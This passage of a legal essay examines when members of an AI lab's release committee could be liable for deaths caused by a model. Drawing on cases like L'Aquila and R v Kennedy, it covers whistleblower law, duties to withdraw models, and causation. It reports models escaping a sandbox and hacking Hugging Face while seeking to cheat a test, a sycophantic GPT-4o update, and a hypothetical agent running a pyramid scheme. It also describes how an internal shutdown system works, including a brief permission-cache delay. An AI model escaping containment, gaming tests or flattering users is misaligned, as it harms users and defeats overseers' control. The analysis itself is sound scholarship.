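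A prosecutor or claimant would still have to show that attending would have made a difference. In *Barnes v. Andrews* (1924), the American judge Learned Hand found that a director of a failing company that made engine starters had neglected his duties, but rejected the claim for the company's losses because nobody had shown that a more attentive director could have saved it. He contrasted this with an unlawful loan, which a single protest might well have stopped. A dangerous release is more like the loan, since it is one identifiable decision that an absent member might have challenged. But if the other four had already read the same warning and dismissed it, it would be hard to prove that a fifth member would have changed their minds.

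### Voting yes because the motion will pass anyway

Suppose D thinks the model is too dangerous but sees that A, B and C will approve it. D votes yes to avoid annoying them. D's vote is still a cause under the NESS test, which doesn't consider why D cast it. D is also more at fault than a member who sincerely but mistakenly believed the model was safe, because D's private doubts are evidence that D knew of the danger.

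D's prediction may also be wrong. If A, B, C and D all privately oppose the release but each expects the other three to support it, the motion passes by four votes to one. Any two of them could have stopped the release by voting against it.

D has a better defence if the yes-vote secured a concession. Perhaps A, B and C would have released the model without restrictions, but agreed to exclude teenagers in return for D's support. D could then argue that the vote reduced the expected harm and that a reasonable person would have made the same bargain. This is an argument about fault, and D would need evidence that the others would not have accepted the restriction without D's vote.

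### Advisers and the L'Aquila earthquake

Advisers may have no vote, but other people act on what they say. A well-known criminal case about expert advice began in the Italian city of L'Aquila after months of small earthquakes. On 31 March 2009 the Civil Protection Department, the government's disaster agency, brought members of its Major Risks Commission and other experts to the city for a meeting. In a recorded phone call, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public.

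At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that he could not rule one out. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed when the interviewer suggested that people relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people.

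In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge, Marco Billi, found that they had assessed the risk superficially and wrongly reassured residents. Relatives testified that some victims used to leave their homes after a tremor, but stayed indoors that night because of what they had heard. Many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but Billi had not blamed the defendants for failing to predict one.

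The prosecution charged the seven with cooperating in a negligent offence, a form of joint liability in Italian law. This made it easier to treat the meeting and the reassurance as one joint failure. In November 2014 the appeal court assessed each defendant separately and acquitted all six scientists. Italy's highest court confirmed the result a year later.

The appeal judges assessed the scientists' statements against the science of the time and found no negligence. They also held that informing the public was not the scientists' job, and did not regard the meeting as a formal session of the commission. The false reassurance came from De Bernardinis, whose claim about the release of energy had no sound scientific basis. The court upheld his conviction only for those deaths where evidence linked his interview to the victim's decision to stay indoors. It reduced his sentence to two years and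 suspended it.

### When leadership can reject the advice

Italian judgments do not bind courts elsewhere, but their reasoning is relevant to a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations leadership may reject. A recommendation can still affect leadership's decision. The residents of L'Aquila were free to ignore De Bernardinis, but the courts held that he had contributed to some of their deaths.

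A prosecutor would need similar evidence that leadership relied on the group. This could be easier to obtain than in L'Aquila, where relatives had to reconstruct the reasons of dozens of residents who had died, because here one person made the decision and can be questioned. If the chief executive had already promised customers a launch date and would have gone ahead regardless of the group's advice, that advice was probably not a cause. The case against the advisers would be much stronger if the chief executive had never approved a model without the group's support.

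Advisers who carefully reported what the tests could show would have a good defence even if the model later killed someone. The L'Aquila acquittals do not help advisers who recommended a release without reading the results. The acquittals also depended on a division between assessing a risk and announcing it, which is less clear at a lab. The L'Aquila scientists could say that an official had misrepresented them to the public, but when an advisory group recommends a release, leadership acts on the recommendation itself. Advisers who recommended against the release are in much the same position as E.

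### When someone softens a warning

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gave dangerous advice to suicidal users in several tests. A manager preparing the committee's summary changes this to "minor remaining issues", and the committee approves the release. The manager has no vote but may be more at fault than any voting member because, like De Bernardinis, the manager replaced a cautious assessment with a reassuring one.

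The prosecution would have to prove that the committee would have refused to approve the model if it had read the original report. The members' own testimony would be unreliable, since they have a reason to say they would have voted no. Investigators could instead look at how the committee responded to similar warnings that reached it unchanged.

German law can also treat someone as the perpetrator of an offence they commit through another person who acts by mistake. Narjes considers applying this rule to committees whose subordinates carry out a harmful decision without understanding it. The rule could also apply to a manager who deliberately deceived the committee, but hardly to one who was merely careless in writing the summary.

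The evaluator did the job by writing an accurate report. The L'Aquila acquittals suggest that if the evaluator later sees the summary and keeps quiet, a court would ask whether correcting it was part of the job. Committee members who did not know about the change may have a defence based on reasonable reliance. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees or experts whom they reasonably believe to be competent. That protection applies to the board and committees it has set up, so it does not automatically cover a group of employees. It also offers little help to a member who noticed that the summary contradicted the test results.

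Sometimes the people in charge receive a warning and reject it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives months before the company's models escaped a test and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. If that account is right, the executives could not claim that a subordinate had kept the danger from them. OpenAI now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

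### What dissent can cost

Dissent may protect employees from later prosecution but put their jobs at risk. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public in October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

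OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific examples. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". On this account, it would have dismissed them whatever their views on safety.

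The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI told Wang the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

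Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers may have been hiding a leak or may just have wanted privacy, and disappearing messages leave less evidence for either side. Twenty House Democrats called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI what they had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

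The public evidence does not settle which account is right. It also does not show that any of the three had voted against a release, so this is not a case of a committee punishing a member like E. The dismissals could still discourage people like E. Korbak and colleagues argue that employees cannot tell what the company allows if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now lead to dismissal. An employee who kept a private copy of a rejected warning as evidence of their dissent might have the same worry.

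OpenAI had faced similar complaints before. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about allegedly illegal restrictions in staff agreements. The article also reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-4 Omni despite employees' concerns about the schedule. The company denied cutting corners on safety.

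### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 has protected some dissenters in California since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the statute's rules for frontier developers or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true. The developer also may not use contracts or internal policies to prevent such reports.

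The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. E would probably qualify, but an engineer who discovered a danger by chance might not, and an outside evaluator would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

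The danger must also be of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident, much the same scale as in OpenAI's May 2026 framework. A warning from E that a chatbot might encourage individual users to kill themselves would not qualify as a report of catastrophic risk. It might qualify if E also reasonably believed that the lab had broken its own published safety framework.

To be protected by SB 53, E must also report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over E, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR and Redwood Research are not on that list, so sharing concerns with them could help make a model safer and still leave the employee without the statute's protection. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives used a type of channel that the statute recognises, provided that their roles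 and the danger they described met its other conditions.

Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, give anyone who files a report monthly updates, and normally share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee who sues must first show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. That second step could decide a dispute like the one at OpenAI, because a vague reference to lost trust would be unlikely to meet that standard.

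California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report to a government agency or a supervisor what they reasonably believe is a legal violation. But approving a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and board members as well as employees. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

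## When is a committee answerable for not withdrawing a model?

Suppose a release committee approved a model on test results that any careful person would have accepted. On 1 March the committee learns that a user killed himself after the model encouraged him to. The committee could order a rollback but leaves the model online, and on 1 April a second user dies in the same way. The members were not careless when they approved the release, so a charge over the second death would concern their failure to withdraw the model in March. Whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger, but would not have required the committee to act on what it learned.

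Criminal courts usually treat a failure to withdraw a model as an omission, which is harder to prosecute than an act. A prosecutor has to prove that a committee member had the duty and the power to act, and that acting would have prevented the death. The member must also have been at fault, for instance by reading the report and ignoring it.

The line between acting and failing to act is not always clear. If the committee votes 4–1 to keep the model online, the four have cast a vote and have also failed to withdraw the model. Narjes notes that the BGH did not separate the two in the leather spray case, where the directors failed to order a recall and also decided against one. The distinction is even harder to draw for a hosted model, because it answers every request on computers that the lab keeps running, whereas a can of spray is already in a customer's cupboard when the directors fail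 to recall it. A prosecutor could argue that the lab actively supplied the fatal conversation, and so avoid having to prove a duty to act. B's lawyer would reply that B did nothing after the release vote and that other people kept the service running.

### Does a lawful release create a duty to withdraw?

People who create a danger often have a duty to remove it. According to Narjes, German law imposes this duty only on those who created the danger by breaching some earlier duty. German courts have applied this rule to drivers, so a driver who obeyed every traffic rule and hit someone who was solely to blame for the accident has only the same general duty to help as any passer-by.

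This is a problem for the prosecution, because A to D seem to have breached no duty when they approved the model. If they had approved it carelessly, a prosecutor could charge them for the vote itself. The duty to withdraw therefore matters most when the release was innocent, but that is also when it is most doubtful that the release created such a duty.

In the leather spray case, the BGH held that a company objectively breaches its duty if it sells a product that endangers people who use it properly, even if nobody at the company was careless. The objection is that this judges the sale by its results. Almost any product that turned out to be harmful would meet the test, so requiring an earlier breach would protect hardly anyone from a duty to withdraw it. The German criminal lawyer Günther Jakobs would instead impose the duty on people who create an unusual risk, even lawfully. A new frontier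 model might well count, but a small update to an existing model might not.

English law is less demanding. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but once he noticed it he had to do what he could to stop it, such as calling the fire brigade. In *R v Evans* (2009), the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to a woman who supplied heroin to her half-sister and did not call for help when she showed signs of an overdose. It was enough that the woman had contributed to a danger she knew, or should have known, was life-threatening. A prosecutor could argue that A contributed to the danger by voting for the release, although neither case involved a decision by an organisation.

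Someone who joined the committee after the release did not help create the danger, so any duty they have to act, like E's, must have some other basis.

### Duties from product law, statutes and promises

German civil law requires manufacturers to monitor their products after selling them and to warn customers or recall the product if necessary. In the leather spray case, the BGH saw reasons to base criminal liability on the same duty, but left the question open because rules about compensation do not automatically justify punishment. The duty to recall is narrower in American law. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of that law, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale. The seller is liable for failing to recall the product only if a statute or official order requires a recall, or if it starts one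 voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Lawyers also disagree about whether an AI model is a product.

Few statutes deal directly with withdrawing a model. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents but not to take the model offline. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. These rules mainly target companies, so a prosecutor would still have to connect the company's duty to a particular person.

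A person's job can give them a duty to act. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld the conviction of a lawyer who headed the internal audit department of Berlin's public street-cleaning company. He knew that the company was overcharging residents and did nothing. He was not a director, but the court found that he had taken on a duty to prevent such wrongdoing when he accepted the post. An employee whose job includes reviewing reports of harm for a release committee might have a similar duty, but one whom the committee consulted only once, before the release, probably would not.

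A lab's published promises can show what such a job involves. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, its safety, security and research teams receive the most serious alerts from its monitoring system. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A team leader who let the activity continue for a day could not easily claim that nobody had expected a pause. But this rule covers training and internal use, and other promises are vaguer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported an expert's view that the company could dispute whether the models had met its cybersecurity threshold. The threshold mentions exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used in the break-in were severe enough. A prosecutor could hardly base a duty to act on a threshold that experts cannot apply with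 confidence.

### What could one member have achieved?

Suppose B has a duty to act but stays silent throughout March. A rollback needs three of five votes, so B cannot order one alone, but B can propose one, vote for it, and warn someone more senior. The court must determine what would have happened if B had done so. In Germany, the prosecution must show with a probability bordering on certainty that the second user would have survived.

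Timing is unlikely to help B. If the committee needed a day to meet and the engineers needed another day to replace the model, a proposal on 1 March would have led to a completed rollback on 3 March, four weeks before the second death. If the second user had died on 2 March, the rollback would have come too late, and B's silence would not have caused that death.

The prosecution must also show that the earlier version of the model was safer. If it would have encouraged the second user in the same way, a rollback would not have saved him, and B would have had to propose taking the service offline. B's lawyer might add that the user would have turned to another company's chatbot. This is speculative, but the prosecution has the burden of proof, so evidence that the user regularly used several chatbots could raise a real doubt.

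B's most obvious excuse is that the others would have refused. Suppose E would have supported a rollback, but A, C and D would have voted against it. B's proposal would have failed by three votes to two, so B's silence made no difference. In the Politburo case, the BGH rejected this excuse by asking what would have happened if every member had done their duty. On that test, the committee would have ordered the rollback. Narjes also reports Puppe's reply that a member cannot use the others' refusal to show that there was no duty to try, because that refusal was not yet certain when the member had to act.

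Puppe's test of causation also applies to the members' silence. Since a rollback needs three supporters out of five, any three members can block it by doing nothing. If all five do nothing, ten different groups of three are each sufficient to block it. Each member belongs to six of these groups, so each member's silence is a cause. If E proposes a rollback and the other four ignore it, only four such groups remain, and E belongs to none of them.

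Other courts might be harder to persuade. In *Barnes v. Andrews*, Learned Hand would not assume that a more attentive director could have saved the company. The committee's history would be important evidence before a court like that. If the committee had previously withdrawn a model at one member's request, B could not easily claim that a proposal would have been pointless.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

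OpenAI has published two accounts of how it released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model in training for responses users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

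The automated tests and the trial users' reactions both favoured release. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although staff also tested the model's answers on subjects such as suicide.

Experienced staff also talked to the model at length before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some thought its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. It had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release tests did not yet include their work.

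Someone then had to choose between the good results and the testers' doubts. OpenAI writes that "we decided to launch the model" because of the positive signals from users, but it does not say which person or group made that decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

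A prosecutor would find little to criticise in the withdrawal itself. OpenAI acted on the day the problem became clear, and applied a quick partial fix while it prepared a complete one. The case would be different if internal messages showed that staff understood the danger on Friday. Families have since sued OpenAI over deaths they link to GPT-4o, but neither account of this update mentions a death.

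The decision to launch is easier to criticise, partly because of what OpenAI later disclosed. The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to the company's focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. The longer account, published later the same week, revealed that the company had received a vague warning before the launch. The model's behaviour also contradicted the section against sycophancy in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

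OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and users liked the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In April 2025, a decision-maker could say that good test results had always seemed more reliable than a tester's unease. That defence has since become harder to make, because anyone at OpenAI who ignored similar unease today would be ignoring a lesson the company has published.

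### How quickly can a lab stop a hosted model?

Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 was faster than the GPT-4o rollback. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* dates the announcement to the same day. After this, members of a release committee could hardly claim that withdrawing a popular hosted model was technically impossible.

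Anthropic disputed that it should have had to withdraw its models. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards, and replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If Anthropic is right, suspending its models prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another company's. Anthropic also argued that if every lab had to withdraw a model for a flaw this narrow, new releases would essentially stop. A workable duty to withdraw would therefore have to depend on how serious and how likely the harm was. A committee member who reasonably judged a reported flaw to be minor would not be at fault for leaving the model online.

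In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for stopping models inside the company. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks research jobs, including training, testing and data processing. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. When a monitoring system detects a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The block can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests.

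The 35-second limit does not apply to ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's public services use a more centralised design with its own way of taking a model offline. Stopping a research job is also simpler than rolling back a public model, which has to leave millions of users with a working earlier version.

An incident two months earlier showed why a lab needs to test such systems. On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If a released model caused a death during such a delay, the people who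 had never checked the shutdown might be more at fault than the person who acknowledged the alert, who might reasonably have believed that the shutdown had worked.

OpenAI responded by pausing the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that its largest planned training runs were still on hold. OpenAI said its new security measures had come at "great cost" and had delayed research. The pauses show that the company will accept large losses to reduce a risk, which weakens any claim that it could not bear the losses from a rollback. But pausing training does not protect people who are already using an earlier model.

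### Weights that nobody can recall

A lab that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing system Drupal, points out in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es that the lab also can't monitor how people use the model or make sure its safeguards stay in place. He thinks the people who controlled a choice should answer for its results.

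The law of omissions leads to a similar conclusion. Members cannot have a duty to recall copies that are beyond their reach. They may still have to take lesser steps, such as removing the lab's own download link, warning the companies that use the model, and publishing a corrected version. But if they fail to take these steps and someone dies, the prosecution must show that whoever ran the copy involved would have heeded a warning. This is like asking whether shops would have obeyed a recall of the leather sprays, except that the lab may not know who has a copy.

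Committee members can therefore be held responsible for an open-weight model mainly for their vote to release it, which they cast when they know least about the harm it may do. Suppose, for example, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a flaw that will kill one user a month. If the lab hosts the model and withdraws it after a month, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If the lab publishes the weights and people use them for three years, the expected number is 0.05 × 36 = 1.8, which is 36 times as high.

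Publishing the weights also has equally lasting benefits. But a committee can keep most of them by hosting the model first and publishing the weights later if no serious problem appears. This only delays the release of a safe model's weights, and it lets the lab withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Hosting first reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a rare or subtle flaw may not appear before the weights are published.

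Members who vote to publish weights should demand stronger evidence of safety than they would for a hosted model, since they cannot plan to correct a mistake later. If they approve a hosted model on weaker evidence because the lab can withdraw it, they should check that someone is watching for harm and has the authority to act. Otherwise the lab may never withdraw the model, even if it causes harm.

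Buytaert argues that governments should block a release only if they have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he expected one eventually. A release committee does not have to meet this standard before refusing a release, because it is deciding what to do with its own lab's model. It can hold back a model that might kill a few people, even if a government would have no good reason to ban it.

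## Are members answerable for harm done by users or by the model itself?

A released model usually harms people through a further act. A user follows its advice or plans an attack with it, or the model does something nobody asked for. A can therefore concede that the vote helped cause the release but deny that the release caused the deaths. A can also argue that nobody on the committee could have foreseen the deaths. Neither argument depends on surplus votes, so a sole decider such as OpenAI's chief executive can make both arguments too.

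### When does a user's act break the chain?

Under English criminal law, a person generally does not cause what another adult freely chooses to do. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision. Simester explains that such a decision breaks the chain of causation even if the defendant could have foreseen it. If a terrorist designs a weapon with the committee's model and kills people with it, the terrorist, not A, causes those deaths, even if evaluators had warned A of the danger.

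Simester bases this rule on the principle that one person's deliberate choice should not make someone else guilty of a crime. In one of his examples, an estate agent lawfully put up a For Sale board outside a house. A competitor then added a second board, which made the display illegal, and the House of Lords quashed the first agent's conviction. Complicity is the general exception, but it requires more than knowledge of the wrongdoing, according to a Just Security article on generative AI.

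The rule gives a committee less protection when the user is young, mentally ill or misinformed. In Kennedy's case, the Lords made exceptions for the young, vulnerable people, and anyone acting under duress, deception or mistake. Kennedy's customer made a different kind of decision from a 15-year-old whom a chatbot has encouraged to commit suicide, or an adult who takes a fatal dose of a medicine because the model wrongly described it as safe.

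In such cases Simester would ask whether the intervening event was extraordinary. In a New Zealand case he discusses, a man named Hart assaulted a woman and left her unconscious on a beach below the high-water mark, and she drowned when the tide came in. Hart caused her death because tides are ordinary. In an American case, a gunshot victim caught scarlet fever from the surgeon and died of it. The attacker did not cause that death, because the infection was a coincidence. If evaluators have already seen a model encourage suicide in tests, a vulnerable user's suicide is more like the tide than the infection.

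Some courts also hold defendants responsible for other people's deliberate wrongdoing that they should have expected. In the *Empress Car* case (1998), a company kept a diesel tank with an unlocked tap in a yard that drained into a river. An unknown person opened the tap. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution, because vandalism of this kind is an ordinary fact of life. On that reasoning, a lab that released a model with weak safeguards should have expected somebody to abuse it. But the Lords later held in Kennedy's case that *Empress Car* did not set a general rule for criminal law.

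The Michigan Court of Appeals applied similar reasoning to homicide in *People v. Crumbley* (2023). It allowed prosecutors to try the parents of a 15-year-old who had killed four students at his school with a gun his father had bought him. The court considered the shooting reasonably foreseeable because the parents knew how troubled their son was and had seen a violent drawing he made that morning. A release committee knows that some of its model's users are dangerous, but seldom knows which ones. The comparison would fit better if staff had identified a particular user as a threat and left the account open, though the release committee probably wouldn't be the one deciding whether to close it.

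Civil courts are more willing than criminal courts to hold a person liable for harm done by someone else. Simester cites an English case in which a decorator left a client's house unlocked for two hours and a thief came in. The decorator had to pay for the stolen goods, although he had not committed the theft. A bereaved family may therefore win a lawsuit against a lab even if a criminal prosecution would fail.

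A defendant may also blame a user who got around the model's safeguards. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks. He would require the developer to prove who the user was and that the user had jailbroken the model, and possibly that the safeguards had been sufficient. This rule makes sense for compensation, since the developer holds the records. It would be harder to justify in a criminal trial, because the prosecution normally has to prove causation and the defendant need only raise a reasonable doubt.

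### What if the act is the model's own?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had no malicious user. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it applies to public products. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely because they were looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

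The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no vote on a public release could have prevented the incident. The decisions that mattered concerned internal use, which a release committee that considers only public launches would not have reviewed. Someone decided to run the tests with reduced safeguards, and nobody applied the monitoring that OpenAI already used on much of its other internal work. Staff also resumed the tests after the models' activity had caused an outage in early July. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

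Simester wrote about people, animals and tides, but his reasoning suggests how a court might treat a model's act. The rule about free human choices stops one citizen from making another guilty. Because a model is not a citizen and no court can convict it, a court would be more likely to treat its act like a tide and ask whether the act was extraordinary.

It would not be enough for A to show that nobody could have predicted exactly what the model did. Simester imagines someone dropping a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream that later splits into two channels, where the ball will set off an explosion if it enters the right-hand one. The person cannot control or predict the ball's route, but still causes the explosion unless it would be extraordinary for the ball to go that way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about foreseeability in civil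 law, where a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm and not the precise way it happens. The paper argues that a model's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk.

A model's hacking is hardly extraordinary when a company has asked it to hack and removed some of its safeguards. A's argument would be stronger if a model built for an unrelated task, such as suggesting recipes, had hacked a bank.

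Several papers from 2026 conclude that criminal law often cannot hold anyone liable when a model acts by itself. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a system's autonomous decisions separate people from the harm so much that prosecutors cannot prove the required state of mind. Krook gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to help run it. Krook thinks neither the user nor the developer would be liable, because neither intended or foresaw the scheme. The hired helpers would be liable only if they knew what they were doing. Across five such scenarios, he counts 20 possible outcomes for the people and systems involved. Liability is clear in only one, where a user deliberately orders a crime, and in nine the party could not be held liable.

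In these papers, the difficulty lies more in proving fault than in proving causation, and how difficult it is depends on what developers knew. Krook accepts that internal tests could show that a developer had foreseen a crime. A developer may honestly be surprised the first time an agent sets up a pyramid scheme, but that surprise would be much harder to believe after several published cases.

Two other papers object to describing the model as the source of its own acts. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that a model which "goes rogue" has crossed a line that people drew, in a situation they did not foresee. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, traces a model's behaviour to five layers of human decisions, from choosing what the model is trained to achieve to monitoring it after release. He would grade each person's responsibility by how specific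 their intention was and how foreseeable the result was. A release committee's choices belong mainly to the deployment layer, where people decide who may use the model and with what safeguards. Hilbert's method would help an investigator find the relevant people, but choosing a training goal does not by itself amount to intending a death or recklessly risking one. He also acknowledges that the law has not settled how to divide responsibility when many people build one system.

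Juries may blame the model anyway. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases, such as one about a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself, and 36 per cent blamed the AI. When told that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked to divide the fault again, they moved much of that blame to the victim or the user. They did so in 27 to 73 per cent of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. Participants could not blame individual employees, so the experiment does not show how they would have treated A. But it suggests that A's lawyer would benefit from calling the model "rogue", which might shift blame to the victim.

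Prosecutors may instead charge the person closest to the machine. *Operational Agency* notes that after a fatal 2018 accident involving an Uber self-driving test vehicle, prosecutors charged the safety driver and found no basis for charging the company. The equivalent at a lab would be the engineer who started the test, even if someone more senior had approved running it with reduced safeguards.

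### Would another lab have released a similar model anyway?

A might add that if the committee had refused, another lab would soon have released an equally dangerous model. In its account of the break-in, OpenAI predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

As an argument about causation, this is weaker than A's plea about surplus votes, because B, C and D actually voted for the release, whereas the other lab has so far released nothing. Under the NESS test, only actual conditions can belong to a sufficient set, so a hypothetical release is irrelevant. In Simester's example, Bob shoots Arnold, who will die of the wound within minutes. Charles then shoots Arnold through the heart and kills him instantly. Charles is the killer even though Arnold was about to die anyway, and the other lab, unlike Bob, has not yet acted.

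The but-for test gives A a slightly better chance, but A would need remarkable evidence. A court asks whether the victim would still have died when they did. A would have to show that the other lab would have released its model in time and that the same person would have used it with the same effect.

The argument is more plausible against a charge of failing to withdraw a model, because courts generally apply the but-for test to omissions. B's lawyer might argue that the user would have turned to another company's chatbot and died anyway. Simester would still reject the defence. He imagines a traveller who dies of thirst in the desert because somebody neglected to fill his water bottles, but who would otherwise have died in a sandstorm the next day. The person who left the bottles empty caused his death, because he died of thirst and not in a sandstorm. Similarly, a death that another chatbot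 would have encouraged is a different death from the one that occurred.

Other labs' conduct matters more when a court considers whether the committee took an unreasonable risk. Suppose another lab has already released a model with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the committee's model has the same chance. If the two risks are independent, the second release nearly doubles the total risk, to 1 − 0.98² = 3.96 per cent. But if the only danger is that one particular terrorist group will use whichever model it can get, the second release may add almost nothing. The committee would need evidence of how far the risks overlap, rather than a general remark about competitors.

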